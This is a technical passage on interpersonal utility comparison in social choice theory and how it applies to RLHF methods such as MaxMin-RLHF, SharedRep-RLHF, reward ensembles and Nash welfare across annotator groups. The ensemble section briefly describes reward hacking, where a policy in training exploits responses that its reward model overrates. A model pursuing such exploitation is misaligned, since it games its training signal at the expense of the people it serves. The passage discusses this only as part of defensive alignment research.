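The table tests formulas one by one. Social choice theorists also start from the comparisons that are meaningful and derive the rules that those comparisons allow. They study rules that take everybody's utilities for at least three options and rank the options. They often require the rule to meet three conditions. It must handle every possible combination of utilities. Under the independence condition, its ranking of two options must depend only on people's utilities for those two. Under the weak Pareto condition, it must rank one option above another if everybody has more utility under the first.

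If the rule must also treat two options as equally good whenever each person is equally well off under both, it amounts to a single ranking of lists of numbers, and nothing else about the options matters. In a 1980 result, Roberts assumed the weak Pareto condition instead and obtained a ranking of lists that decides between two options whenever it strictly favours one option's list over the other's. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* makes a minor correction to that result. Roberts' theorem matters because Arrow's impossibility result assumes only weak Pareto.

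Arrow proved in 1951 that if utilities convey only each person's order of preference, the three conditions allow only dictatorship, in which one person's every strict preference becomes society's. In 1970 Sen extended the result to utilities on interval scales, showing that knowing the relative sizes of each person's utility gaps does not help if utilities cannot be compared between people. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, repeat Sen's explanation that a ratio of gaps requires at least three utility values per person, while independence allows the rule to use only two when it ranks a pair of options.

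Suppose a rule for two groups ranks y3, which is worth 3 to A and 0 to B, above y1, which is worth 0 to A and 2 to B. Changing each group's offset and unit separately can turn A's 0 and 3 into any other pair of numbers in the same order, and can do the same to B's 2 and 0. The rule must therefore follow A's preference whenever the groups disagree, however little A gains and however much B loses, which makes A the dictator. If the rule ranked y1 above y3 instead, B would be the dictator. The rule can't rank y3 and y1 as tied, because it would then also have to tie y1 with a version of y3 that is slightly better for both groups, and the Pareto condition requires that version to rank above the original y3.

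Some theorists avoid this problem by giving up independence. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, then adds them up. In the running example, this gives totals of 1, 1.08 and 1, so y2 wins. Arrow objected that adding an option everybody considers worst can change the winner. If a fourth response is worth −1 to A and −10 to B, the totals for the original three become 1.25, 1.46 and 1.83, and y3 wins.

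Unit comparability allows a rule that keeps independence and has no dictator. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that ranking options by total utility is the only such rule that also meets two further conditions. The first is anonymity, meaning that the ranking stays the same if people swap all their utilities. The second is a stronger Pareto condition, under which an option is better if it benefits somebody and harms nobody. Their proof, adapted from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty, shows that any two lists of utilities with the same total must be equally good. Take the lists (0, 4) and (3, 1). Anonymity allows reordering the second as (1, 3). Separate offsets then allow subtracting 3 from the second person's value in both lists, which leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). These are reorderings of each other, so they must rank equally. For longer lists, the same two steps repeat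 until both lists contain only zeros. If one list has a larger total, the Pareto condition makes it better.

If we drop anonymity but assume that tiny changes in values never cause a jump in the ranking, the remaining formulas are weighted sums. With or without anonymity, no remaining formula favours the worse off. A developer who accepts these conditions and has only reward differences as evidence therefore can't justify maximin or any other formula that gives priority to a group because it has less.

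Even the sum needs more than a shared unit, because the reward scale might be nonlinear. Wodak (2018), in *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?*, discusses a standard philosophical example in which two groups have well-being of 50 and 50 in one society and 10 and 90 in another. The totals are equal if each step on the scale is the same size. If the reported figures compress the low end of the scale, the true totals might be 130 for the first society and 88.75 for the second. The table considers only offsets and changes of unit, so it doesn't show which formulas survive a nonlinear scale.

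Level comparability without unit comparability leads to leximin. Any change is admissible if it preserves the order of all the values and is the same for everybody. Suppose one option gives two people 2 and 3, and another gives them 1 and 9. The worse-off person prefers (2, 3) and the better-off person prefers (1, 9). A common change could turn 1, 2, 3 and 9 into 1, 1.01, 3 and 1,000, so the rule cannot consider how much each person stands to gain. It must settle all conflicts of this form in favour of the worse off, or all of them in favour of the better off. D'Aspremont and Gevers assume anonymity, the strong Pareto condition, independence, and that people who are indifferent between all the options do not affect the ranking. Under these assumptions, the only possible rules are leximin and its mirror image, which puts the best off first. A minimal equity condition excludes the mirror image.

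When people's rewards share an offset and a unit, rules can use both levels and gains. This allows many more rules, including rank-weighted sums. Deschamps and Gevers showed in the late 1970s that also requiring a rule to ignore people whom a choice does not affect leaves essentially only sums, leximin and leximax.

D'Aspremont and Gevers show that giving groups a shared zero but separate units doesn't make their levels comparable if the shared zero is itself arbitrary. Suppose we add 1 to both groups' values, triple B's, then subtract 1 from both. A's values are unchanged, but a value v for B has become 3(v + 1) − 1, or 3v + 2. Two shared shifts and a change of B's unit have given B an offset of its own. The result is equivalent to having no comparisons between people, so Arrow's theorem again implies a dictator.

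### A natural zero for pleasure

The answer changes if each person's scale has a fixed zero. Skyrms and Narens (2019) argue in *Measuring the hedonimeter* that pleasure has one. They measure the value of an experience by its intensity and duration, so an experience that lasts no time must have a value of zero. This zero is a fact about pleasure, but each person's unit remains arbitrary.

When each person's scale has a meaningful zero but an arbitrary unit, changing one person's unit can change which option has the larger sum, but not which has the larger product. Suppose option P is worth 5 to Peter and 2 to Paul, and option Q is worth 4 to Peter and 3 to Paul. Both sums are 7, and Q has the larger product, 12 to 10. Multiplying Peter's scale by 100 gives P the larger sum, 502 to 403, but Q still has the larger product, 1,200 to 1,000.

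Separate ratio scales undercut a common reason for recommending the Nash product, which is that it appears to favour equality. In another of Skyrms and Narens's examples, one way of sharing fruit gives Adam 1 and Eve 20, and a second gives them 5 each. The product is higher for the second division, at 25 against 20. Multiplying Adam's scale by 20, which is admissible, changes the values to 20 each for the first division, and to 100 for Adam and 5 for Eve for the second. The product still favours the second division, which now looks like the unequal one. A developer with separate ratio scales could therefore use the Nash product consistently, but could not claim that it helps the worse-off group, because there would be no fact about which group is worse off.

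To combine pains, Skyrms and Narens multiply their sizes and put a minus sign in front. Pains of 1 and 20 give −20, while pains of 5 and 5 give −25, so the formula ranks the first outcome as better even though one person bears nearly all the suffering. Skyrms and Narens find no sensible formula for cases where some people have pleasure and others have pain.

The reason is a theorem that Tsui and Weymark proved in 1997. If a continuous ranking of all lists of positive and negative values satisfies weak Pareto and is unaffected by rescaling each person's values separately, it must be strongly dictatorial, meaning that it ranks lists exactly as one person's values do. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a short proof.

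With two people, A and B, the argument begins by comparing other lists with (0, 0). Separate rescaling can turn any list in which A's value is positive and B's is negative into any other such list, so all of them must rank on the same side of (0, 0). The same goes for lists in which A's value is negative and B's is positive. Suppose both kinds rank below (0, 0). By the Pareto condition, (0, −1) must also rank below it. By continuity, a small enough loss for A, (−δ, 0), ranks above (0, −1), and a still smaller loss for B, (0, −ε), ranks above (−δ, 0). But multiplying B's values by ε turns (0, −1) into (0, −ε) and leaves (−δ, 0) unchanged, so (0, −ε) must rank below (−δ, 0), which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that both kinds cannot rank above (0, 0). The sign of one person's value therefore settles every comparison with (0, 0), and continuity and rescaling extend that person's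 control to all other comparisons.

The power family has problems with negative values even with a shared unit. When γ is 1/2, the formula requires the square root of a negative number. When γ is 3, it is defined but counts a fall from −1 to −2 as an improvement. Nebel proves in *Utils and Shmutils* that no formula can both survive common rescaling and cover positive and negative values if it adds up an increasing function of each person's value and gives gains less weight the better off the person is. Centred rewards are negative for some responses by construction, so a developer who centres them cannot apply the Nash product or a power formula without moving zero again.

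### Restating the rule when the scale changes

Some economists and philosophers think the test is too strict. A gardener who brings her plants indoors when the temperature falls below 0 °C can follow the same rule with a Fahrenheit thermometer by restating the threshold as 32 °F, because both numbers represent the freezing point of water. Nebel makes the same point with boiling water, and argues that welfare formulas can contain thresholds and other constants whose numerical values change along with the units.

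The argument starts from Sen's 1977 observation that a doubling of everybody's welfare numbers could mean either that everybody is twice as well off or that someone has halved the unit of measurement. The test requires the ranking to stay the same in both cases, though only the change of unit leaves welfare itself unchanged. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, illustrate the difference with a rule that maximises the sum if everybody reaches a minimum acceptable level, and otherwise uses maximin. Option x gives two people 40 and 70, and option y gives them 50 each. If the minimum is 25, both options pass, and x wins on the sum. If the unit is halved, the minimum becomes 50 and the same numbers describe people who are half as well off. Option x now leaves someone below the minimum, so maximin applies and y wins. Morreau and Weymark therefore attach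 a description of the scale to each set of numbers, and let the ranking of numbers vary with the scale.

Nebel keeps a single formula and gives its constants units. In the exponential formula, λ is measured per unit of welfare, so if the unit halves and all the values double, λ halves and the ranking stays the same. Physicists treat the gravitational constant the same way. Nebel objects that Morreau and Weymark abandon the search for one function that works on every scale. In later work, Nebel drops the numbers and ranks distributions of the welfare properties they represent.

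The exponential family's results can change when all rewards are multiplied by the same positive constant, but that is no reason to reject it if someone can specify λ relative to a meaningful unit. Bradley–Terry rewards supply a candidate unit, although it reflects how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much they benefit.

Offsets are a harder case. A developer who applied maximin with B's original rewards could restate the rule after adding 3 to them, by maximising the lower of A's reward and B's reward minus 3. The restated rule still selects y2. But a developer who began with the shifted rewards would have selected y3, and could restate that rule for the original rewards by adding 3 to B's. Both developers are consistent, yet they deploy different responses, because restating a rule preserves its original choice without giving a reason to prefer the offset it started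 with.

The gardener has such a reason, because freezing damages plants, and she can find the freezing point on any thermometer by putting it in melting ice. We can convert between Celsius and Fahrenheit because both scales have readings for the same ice. By contrast, without independent evidence of B's level, B's original and shifted rewards are rival hypotheses about how well off B is, and nobody knows how to convert either to A's scale. Preference data cannot distinguish a real change in B's level from a change in how someone records it, a distinction that Nebel, and Morreau and Weymark, want to protect.

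Each response in the preference data can serve as a fixed reference point. A developer can therefore require that B do at least as well as under y1, and can restate that threshold after any offset. Relative to y1, B's rewards are 0, −0.5 and −2 in both versions, so the rule excludes y2 and y3 in both. However, this threshold concerns only B. A's members can also judge y1, but the two groups' choices don't show that y1 leaves them equally well off.

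Arrow used the term "extended sympathy" for the kind of judgement that would connect two people's levels. An observer judges that it is better to be herself in one situation than to be somebody else in another. Ordinary preference collection never includes such judgements. To make one, an annotator would have to imagine having another person's needs and tastes as well as receiving their answer. D'Aspremont and Gevers leave open whether different observers would reach the same conclusion.

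## Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

To apply maximin to two groups, a developer has to know how far one group's zero lies above or below the other's, and preference data don't provide this. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule anyway, using a separate reward model for each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) describes this method as the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences, so the treatment of zero in *MaxMin-RLHF* affects later work too.

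### From annotators to a policy

Chakraborty and colleagues first show why a single reward model can fail a minority. They define a group's alignment gap as how much more the group values its own best policy than the policy trained on everybody's pooled preferences. They prove a lower bound on this gap, and the bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses controlled preference data and reaches the same conclusion about minorities. The group's offset appears in both values and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on where zero lies.

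The proposed remedy starts by sorting annotators into clusters with expectation-maximisation. The developer chooses the number of clusters and starts with one reward model for each. For each annotator and each model, the algorithm multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives to the annotator's choices. It assigns each annotator to the model with the highest product, then refits each model to the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it. It repeats these steps until the clusters stop changing.

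Suppose an annotator chose y3 over both y1 and y2. Group A's model gives those choices a joint probability of 0.95 × 0.88, or about 84%, and group B's gives them about 2%, so the annotator joins group A. Adding a constant to either model's rewards would change neither probability, so it would not affect the clustering.

With the reward models fixed, training the policy is a loop:

1. Estimate each group's average reward under the current policy.
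2. Select the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy to increase that group's reward, minus the usual KL penalty.
4. Return to the first step.

The algorithm compares reward levels across separately fitted models only when it selects the group with the lowest average. A constant added to all of one group's rewards can change which group is selected, but it does no harm in the update that follows, which concerns one group at a time. Chakraborty and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In a common alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the constant cancels explicitly. As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out, GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by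 the standard deviation. The subtraction removes any constant added to all the rewards.

The algorithms and appendices of *MaxMin-RLHF* don't mention any step that puts the reward models on a common level before comparing them, and the paper doesn't link to any code that might include one. Without such a step, the levels would come from the sources described earlier, such as the networks' starting weights.

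The worst-group rule has an older use in which this problem doesn't arise. Diana, Gill and colleagues, in *Minimax Group Fairness*, judge a prediction algorithm by its worst outcome across groups. If the outcome is an error rate, it has a meaningful zero, which a learned reward lacks. Zero means no errors for every group, and anyone with the correct labels can count the errors.

### Three offsets and three answers

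In the running example, maximin picks y2 with the original rewards, and adding 3 to each of B's rewards changes the pick to y3. Subtracting 2 from B's original rewards instead makes them 0, −0.5 and −2. B then has the lower reward, or ties for it, under every response, so maximin picks y1, where B's reward is highest. Shifting B's rewards by a constant can therefore make maximin pick any response in the table, even though B's members make the same choices in all three cases.

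A policy can also randomise. Suppose it produces y3 with probability q and y2 otherwise. With the original rewards, A's value is 1 + 2q and B's is 1.5 − 1.5q. Raising q helps A and hurts B, so the lower value is highest when the two are equal, at q = 1/7, where both groups get 9/7. No policy can give both groups more than 9/7. If we weight A's reward by 3/7 and B's by 4/7, the weighted total is 8/7 for y1 and 9/7 for y2 and y3, so no mixture has a total above 9/7. If both groups got more than 9/7, the total would be above 9/7 too.

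Randomising doesn't change the other two answers. After subtracting 2, B's reward is at most 0, and y1 gives both groups 0. After adding 3, A's reward is at most 3, and y3 gives both groups 3.

MaxMin-RLHF also includes the KL penalty. The table's last column shows the result when β is 1 and the reference model gives each response a probability of one third.

| Added to B's rewards | Best single response | Best mixture | Best policy with the KL penalty (y1, y2, y3) |
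|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | y1 | y1 | 57%, 35%, 8% |
| 0 | y2 | y2 with probability 6/7, y3 with 1/7 | 35%, 36%, 29% |
| 3 | y3 | y3 | 4%, 11%, 84% |

The last policy is the same as the one produced by training on A's rewards alone, and the first is the same as the one produced by training on B's alone. With 3 added to B's rewards, the average reward under the reference model is 1.33 for A and 4.17 for B, so the algorithm starts by improving A's reward. When it finishes, A's average is 2.65 and B's is 3.26. A's is still lower, so the algorithm never trains on B's rewards. Any constant above about 2.4 has this effect, and any constant below about −1.1 makes the algorithm train only on B's rewards. An unmeasured constant can therefore make a method designed to protect every group ignore one of them completely.

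For offsets in between, the policy is a compromise that depends on the offset. *MPO* (2025) relates maximin to the more familiar approach of maximising a weighted sum of rewards, in which the developer sets the weights. Maximin instead uses the weights that make the best achievable weighted sum as small as possible. In the last column of the table, the weight on A is 37% with the original rewards, zero after subtracting 2 and 100% after adding 3, so choosing an offset amounts to choosing how much each group counts.

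The algorithm averages each group's reward over all prompts before it compares groups. With two groups and 1,000 prompts, there are 2,000 free constants, but only the difference between B's average offset and A's affects the comparison. This difference depends on which prompts users send. If B's offsets are high for medical prompts and low for legal ones, more medical questions can make A look worse off even though every response is as good for A as before.

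### Why any efficient policy can win

The example has only three responses, but the result is general. A policy is weakly efficient if no other available policy gives every group a higher value. Let π be any weakly efficient policy, and let V(g, π) be its value to group g. For each group g, we can subtract V(g, π) from all of that group's rewards. These subtractions are offsets, so no comparison can rule them out.

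Under the new rewards, π gives every group exactly 0. If another policy had a lowest value above 0, it would give every group more than π does, which would contradict the assumption that π is weakly efficient. So π is a maximin policy.

Conversely, whatever the offsets, maximin never selects a policy that gives every group less than some alternative does, because the alternative has a higher minimum. The policies that maximin can select as the offsets vary are therefore exactly the weakly efficient ones. Without a shared zero, maximin lets a developer rule out a policy only when another is better for every group.

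The offsets in the table come from this construction. Subtracting 2 from B's rewards makes A's and B's rewards equal at y1, and adding 3 instead makes them equal at y3. Maximin then picks the response where the rewards are equal, because every other response gives at least one group a lower reward.

Weak efficiency does exclude some policies. An even mixture of y1 and y3 gives A 1.5 and B 1, while producing y2 70% of the time and y3 30% gives A 1.6 and B 1.05, so no offset can make maximin choose the even mixture. But weak efficiency still allows some waste. Suppose a fourth response is worth 3 to A, like y3, and −1 to B. If B's offset is high enough, A is the worse-off group under both responses and maximin ranks them equally, although y3 is better for B. Leximin would break the tie in favour of y3. By the same argument, leximin with free offsets can select exactly the policies on which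 no group can gain without another losing.

The proof does not depend on the number of groups, the kinds of policies available or the form of the reward. It also holds with the KL penalty, which is the same for every group, so we can subtract it from each group's value and then apply the same argument.

Extreme results are less likely in practice, because no adversary chooses the offsets. Separately trained networks may start from the same pretrained weights, and regularisation pulls their rewards towards zero. If A's and B's rewards are each centred on zero, for example, the best mixture is 81% y2 and 19% y3, close to the original answer. But centring forces every group to have the same average reward, so a developer who relies on it has assumed part of the answer to the question maximin was supposed to settle.

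### What the experiments measured

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model, with film reviews. In the simulated preference data, 80% of the annotators preferred text with positive sentiment and 20% preferred shorter text. A policy trained on a single reward model wrote positive but long responses, while the maximin policy wrote positive, short ones. This suggests that the offsets in that run were moderate, since a large offset would have left one of the two preferences out of training.

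The larger experiments used the language model Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. In the first pair, the majority wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the minority wanted ones that only a PhD student in the field could. The second pair disagreed about whether answers should be concise or include all the background. In the third, the majority wanted friendly, funny answers, and the minority wanted unfriendly ones. Expectation-maximisation placed every user in the right cluster after four iterations.

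With equal numbers of users from the first pair, a single reward model correctly predicted 70.4% of the minority's choices. When the majority outnumbered the minority by two to one, accuracy for the minority fell to 48.8%, and at ten to one it was 42%, worse than guessing. Accuracy for the majority increased from 66.8% to 71.6%. These figures measure predictions of choices within each group, so offsets can't affect them. They support using separate reward models.

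Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, from each group's point of view. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won. The ratios are of majority to minority users in the data for the single reward model.

| Policy | Simple | Expert | Concise | Detailed | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
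| Maximin | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

A win rate is the probability that members of a group prefer one policy's answer to another's. It depends only on differences within the group, and its midpoint of 50% means that the group is as likely to prefer the original model as the new one. The top row therefore shows that all six groups preferred the maximin policy to the original model more often than not. Policies can also be compared within a column. The unfriendly group preferred the maximin policy's answers to the original model's 55.56% of the time, but preferred answers from the policy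 trained on ten-to-one data only 45% of the time.

Within a row, however, the friendly group's 57.78% and the unfriendly group's 55.56% don't show that the unfriendly group is worse off, or that the two groups are nearly equally well off. Each figure is how often a group prefers the new answer to the original model's. It doesn't measure how much better the new answer is, and the original model may already have suited one group much better than the other. In the running example, which group is worst off depends on the offset, but y3's win rates against y1 are the same for every offset.

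The win rates therefore don't show whether the algorithm selected the right group at any point in training, or how much of the improvement comes from maximin. Every policy it was compared with used one reward model, and none maximised the sum of two, which needs no shared zero. The description of the experiments suggests that the maximin policy's reward models came from an even mix of users. If so, the fairest comparison is with the policy trained on one-to-one data, which maximin beats by about 1 to 8 percentage points. With 50 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the stronger evidence is that maximin leads in all six columns.

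### Later worst-group methods

Mukherjee and colleagues found a different weakness in MaxMin-RLHF. When they repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities, the method served the minority badly until it made up about 20% of the data, because a reward model fitted to few comparisons is inaccurate. In their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, all groups share a network layer that scores a few underlying traits, such as brevity, so the minority's reward model can learn about the traits from everybody's comparisons. Each group's reward is a weighted average of the trait scores, with weights that sum to one.

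This helped most when the minority was small. With a minority of 1%, the minority's average score in the film-review task rose from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for a policy trained on the true scores. With a minority of 5%, its average score on school mathematics problems rose from 0.137 to 0.288. At 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF did slightly better on the mathematics problems. Mukherjee and colleagues could measure these results on known scales because they designed the scoring formulas themselves, but the learned rewards used to select the worst-off group during training had no such scale.

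Sharing traits links the groups' offsets but doesn't determine them. Suppose A gives a trait 80% of the weight and B gives it 20%. If the network adds 5 to every response's score on that trait, A's rewards increase by 4 and B's by 1. No one's choice probabilities change, but A's rewards have risen by 3 relative to B's. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty to guard against overrated responses, but the penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

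Mukherjee and colleagues mention a variant that measures values relative to a fixed reference, but omit it for simplicity. It comes from earlier work on a single reward. If the reference were the features of a particular response, each group's offset would cancel, and the method would compare the groups' gains over that response instead of their reward levels.

According to the paper's Lemma 4.1, the worst-off group under maximin is the one whose own best policy, with the KL penalty, has the highest entropy. In the running example, the entropy is 0.52 for A's best policy and 0.88 for B's, so the worst-off group should be B. Adding 3 to B's rewards changes neither entropy but makes A the group with the lower reward, so the lemma can't be right for both versions. Its proof drops the logarithm of the constant that rescales each group's policy to sum to one, and that constant contains the group's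 offset. The paper's estimate of how much data the method needs to find the worst-off group relies on this lemma.

In a further experiment, two pretrained reward models scored dialogues with an AI assistant for helpfulness and harmlessness. The minority's score was helpfulness alone, while the majority's was 30% helpfulness and 70% harmlessness. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the majority had the lower reward, because its average scores were negative and the minority's were positive. But this pattern does not hold for all the policies they report. Under MaxMin-RLHF both groups' averages were negative, and under the policy trained on the true scores both were positive, with the majority's higher (0.442 against 0.032).

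Even a consistent pattern would have depended on the harmlessness model's zero. Adding 0.25 to all its scores would raise the majority's average by 0.175 and leave the minority's unchanged. This would not change which response anyone prefers, but it would make the minority the lower-scoring group under MaxMin-RLHF at both minority sizes tested, 1% and 10%.

Other recent work addresses the scale of rewards more directly. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) observes that many methods assume rewards are comparable across contexts, and warns that normalising them carelessly can give more weight to whichever preferences have the most variable rewards. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that ordinary GRPO, given several rewards at once, tends to optimise the one with the highest variance. In a translation task, it improved readability but neglected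 consistency with the source. The paper proposes standardising each reward separately before combining them, which removes both offsets and differences in unit.

Standardising each group's rewards works when the rewards are summed, but it can't be applied unchanged to maximin. If a developer standardises each group's rewards over the current policy's responses, every group's average becomes zero, so the algorithm has no lowest group to select. To keep the comparison, the developer has to standardise against a reference that stays fixed as the policy changes, and the choice of reference determines which group counts as worst off.

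*Projection Optimization* (2025) treats maximin as a limiting case of a method that moves several average rewards towards a target set, such as the set where every reward exceeds a threshold. Using one threshold for separately learned rewards also requires them to share a zero. The MinMax-DPO algorithm described in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) doesn't need a shared zero, because it minimises the largest regret of any subgroup, and adding a constant to a group's reward doesn't change its regret.

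### Taking the minimum over an ensemble

The same mistake can occur with a single population. A policy in training tends to find responses that its reward model overrates, which is known as reward hacking. One defence is to train several reward models on the same data and combine their scores cautiously, for example by taking the minimum. A response then needs a good score from every model, so an error in one of them does less damage.

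However, each model has its own offset for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that if these offsets differ between models, statistics such as the minimum and the median become "meaningless". The offsets do no harm when the score differences between responses are the same for every model, because the minimum then always comes from the same model and ranks the responses correctly. They matter when those differences vary between models, which is when the ensemble is supposed to help. If one model's scores for a prompt are far below the others', the minimum is always that model's score, so an ensemble of five behaves like that one model on that prompt.

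Eisenstein and colleagues align the models by adding a penalty during training. For each pair of responses in the data, the penalty is a small multiple of the square of the two rewards' sum. Placing the two rewards symmetrically around zero avoids the penalty without making the model any worse at predicting choices. For example, rewards of 0 and 3 become −1.5 and 1.5.

This puts the models on a common level, but the level depends on the training pair. For example, two models might disagree as strongly as A and B do in the running example. If the training pair was y1 and y3, the first model's rewards for y1, y2 and y3 become −1.5, −0.5 and 1.5, and the second's become 1, 0.5 and −1, so y2 has the highest minimum reward across the two models. If the pair was y2 and y3, the rewards become −2, −1 and 1 for the first model and 1.25, 0.75 and −0.75 for the second, so y3 has the highest minimum.

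Such a convention is defensible for an ensemble, because all the models estimate the same people's preferences. Maximising the minimum then favours responses that every model rates well relative to a reference point, and the choice of reference point is a choice about how to be cautious. If A and B are instead groups of people, using the same penalty would amount to claiming that the two groups are equally well off halfway between two responses, and nothing in the data supports that claim.

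In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, combining rewards cautiously mattered less than using diverse models. They tested ensembles of five reward models on summarising posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing factually consistent summaries. The minimum performed worse overall than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, although it slightly outperformed the mean for smaller models on one summarisation task. Differences between the formulas were generally small. When the largest reward models chose the best of many candidate summaries, a typical single model's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging the rewards from models that differed only in the last stage of training raised this to 87.3%, and averaging those from separately pretrained models raised it to 90%.

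When every reward model in an ensemble makes the same mistake, no formula for combining their rewards can correct it, and aligning their zeros can't reveal it. For example, during reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists grew to about half, from 8% in the preference data, because every model in the ensemble rewarded lists.

Many later designs avoid taking the minimum. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys ensembles that share most of one network to save computation, and others that average the models' parameters into a single reward model. Averaging rewards doesn't require aligning their zeros, since the average of several constants is another constant. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still combines ensemble members pessimistically, but its members are policies, each trained directly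 on a separate part of the preference data.

A policy's implied reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. Adding a constant to these rewards would make the probabilities no longer sum to one, so their level is fixed. For the best policies in the running example, the implied rewards are −2.07, −1.07 and 0.93 for A, and 0.54, 0.04 and −1.46 for B. Maximising the lower of the two groups' rewards selects y2. The level of these rewards comes from the reference model and β, and it would be no better than centring as evidence about which of two groups is worse off.

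## Nash welfare and other curved formulas

Maximin depends only on the worst-off group's value, while the sum ignores how value is distributed. Researchers who want something in between often apply a curve to each group's value before adding. If the curve is f, a policy's welfare is f(V_A) + f(V_B), where V_A and V_B are its average rewards for groups A and B. A small gain for A raises welfare by the gain times the slope of f at V_A, so the slope acts as A's weight. A concave curve flattens as it rises, so it gives the most weight to the groups with the lowest values.

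If f is a straight line, adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change the group's weight, because the slope is the same everywhere. If f is concave, adding a positive constant moves the group to a flatter part of the curve and reduces its weight. The formula can therefore favour low values only after someone decides where each group sits on the curve, and preference comparisons contain no information about that.

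For the Nash product the curve is the logarithm, since maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. A group with reward v has weight 1/v, the slope of the logarithm at v. If a developer adds a constant C to everybody's rewards, that weight becomes 1/(v + C). Under y2, A's reward is 1 and B's is 1.5, so with no constant, a small gain to A counts 1.5 times as much as an equal gain to B. With C at 10, the weights are 1/11 and 1/11.5, and A's gain counts about 4.5% more than B's.

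### From the product to the sum

The table shows how C affects the running example. Each entry is the geometric mean of the two groups' rewards after adding C to each, minus C. If both groups received this reward, the Nash formula would give the same score as it does for the actual pair of rewards.

| C | y1 | y2 | y3 | Nash choice | Share of y3 in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 0 | y2 | 25% |
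| 1 | 0.73 | 1.24 | 1.00 | y2 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.24 | 1.24 | tie | 50% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 1.40 | y3 | 100% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.49 | y3 | 100% |
| Plain average | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | | |

Maximising the product selects y2 until C passes 3 and y3 after that, while maximin selects y2 for every C. If the policy can randomise, the Nash choice shifts gradually. The best mixture contains only y2 and y3, and the probability of y3 rises by 1/12 for each unit increase in C until it reaches 1 at C = 9.

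As C grows, the entries approach the plain averages. For large C, log(C + v) is approximately log C + v/C − v²/(2C²). If we sum this over the groups, drop the log C terms and multiply by C, we get the sum of the values minus the sum of their squares divided by 2C. For a given total, the sum of squares is larger when the values are unequal, so the second term penalizes inequality, and this penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/C.

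Separate constants have a larger effect. Adding more than 0.75 to B's rewards alone makes the Nash product select y3, and adding more than 3 to A's alone makes it select y1. In general, free offsets let the Nash product select any policy that maximises some weighted sum of the groups' values with positive weights. To see why, take such a policy and choose offsets that make its value to each group equal to 1 divided by that group's weight. The slope of the logarithm at each value is then the group's weight. A logarithm lies below its tangent, so switching to another policy can't raise the sum of logarithms by more than it raises the weighted sum, and it doesn't raise the weighted sum at all. (Shrinking all the weights by the same factor keeps every value positive.)

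### A constant that keeps values positive

The Nash product needs positive values, and learned rewards are often negative. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper revised in 2026, solve this by adding a constant, and they are unusually explicit about what it does. They describe each prompt and response by a list of numbers, the feature vector φ. Group m has its own list of weights θ_m, and its reward is

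r_m = θ_m · φ + C0

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If no weight vector is longer than b and no feature vector is longer than L, the first term is never below −bL. Setting C0 above bL therefore makes every value positive. Zhong and colleagues note that C0 cancels from every comparison, that different choices of C0 may lead to different welfare-maximising policies, and that all their guarantees are conditional on the choice.

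Their algorithm first estimates each group's weights from comparisons labelled by group. It assumes that the weight vectors, which have d entries, are all combinations of a much smaller number r of shared directions, so each group's data help to estimate the directions for everyone. It then builds a confidence set around each estimate, containing the weights that are plausible given the data. It scores each candidate policy by its Nash welfare under the least favourable weights in these sets, and selects the policy with the highest score. This pessimism protects against choosing policies that look good only because there is little data about them.

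With M groups and n comparisons from each, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

K × √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n]

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here K measures how well the comparisons cover the kinds of response that the best policy would give. Quadrupling the data halves the bound, and adding groups shrinks the middle term because more people contribute to the shared directions. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of K√(r/n), so with many groups their method is within a factor of about √r of the best possible.

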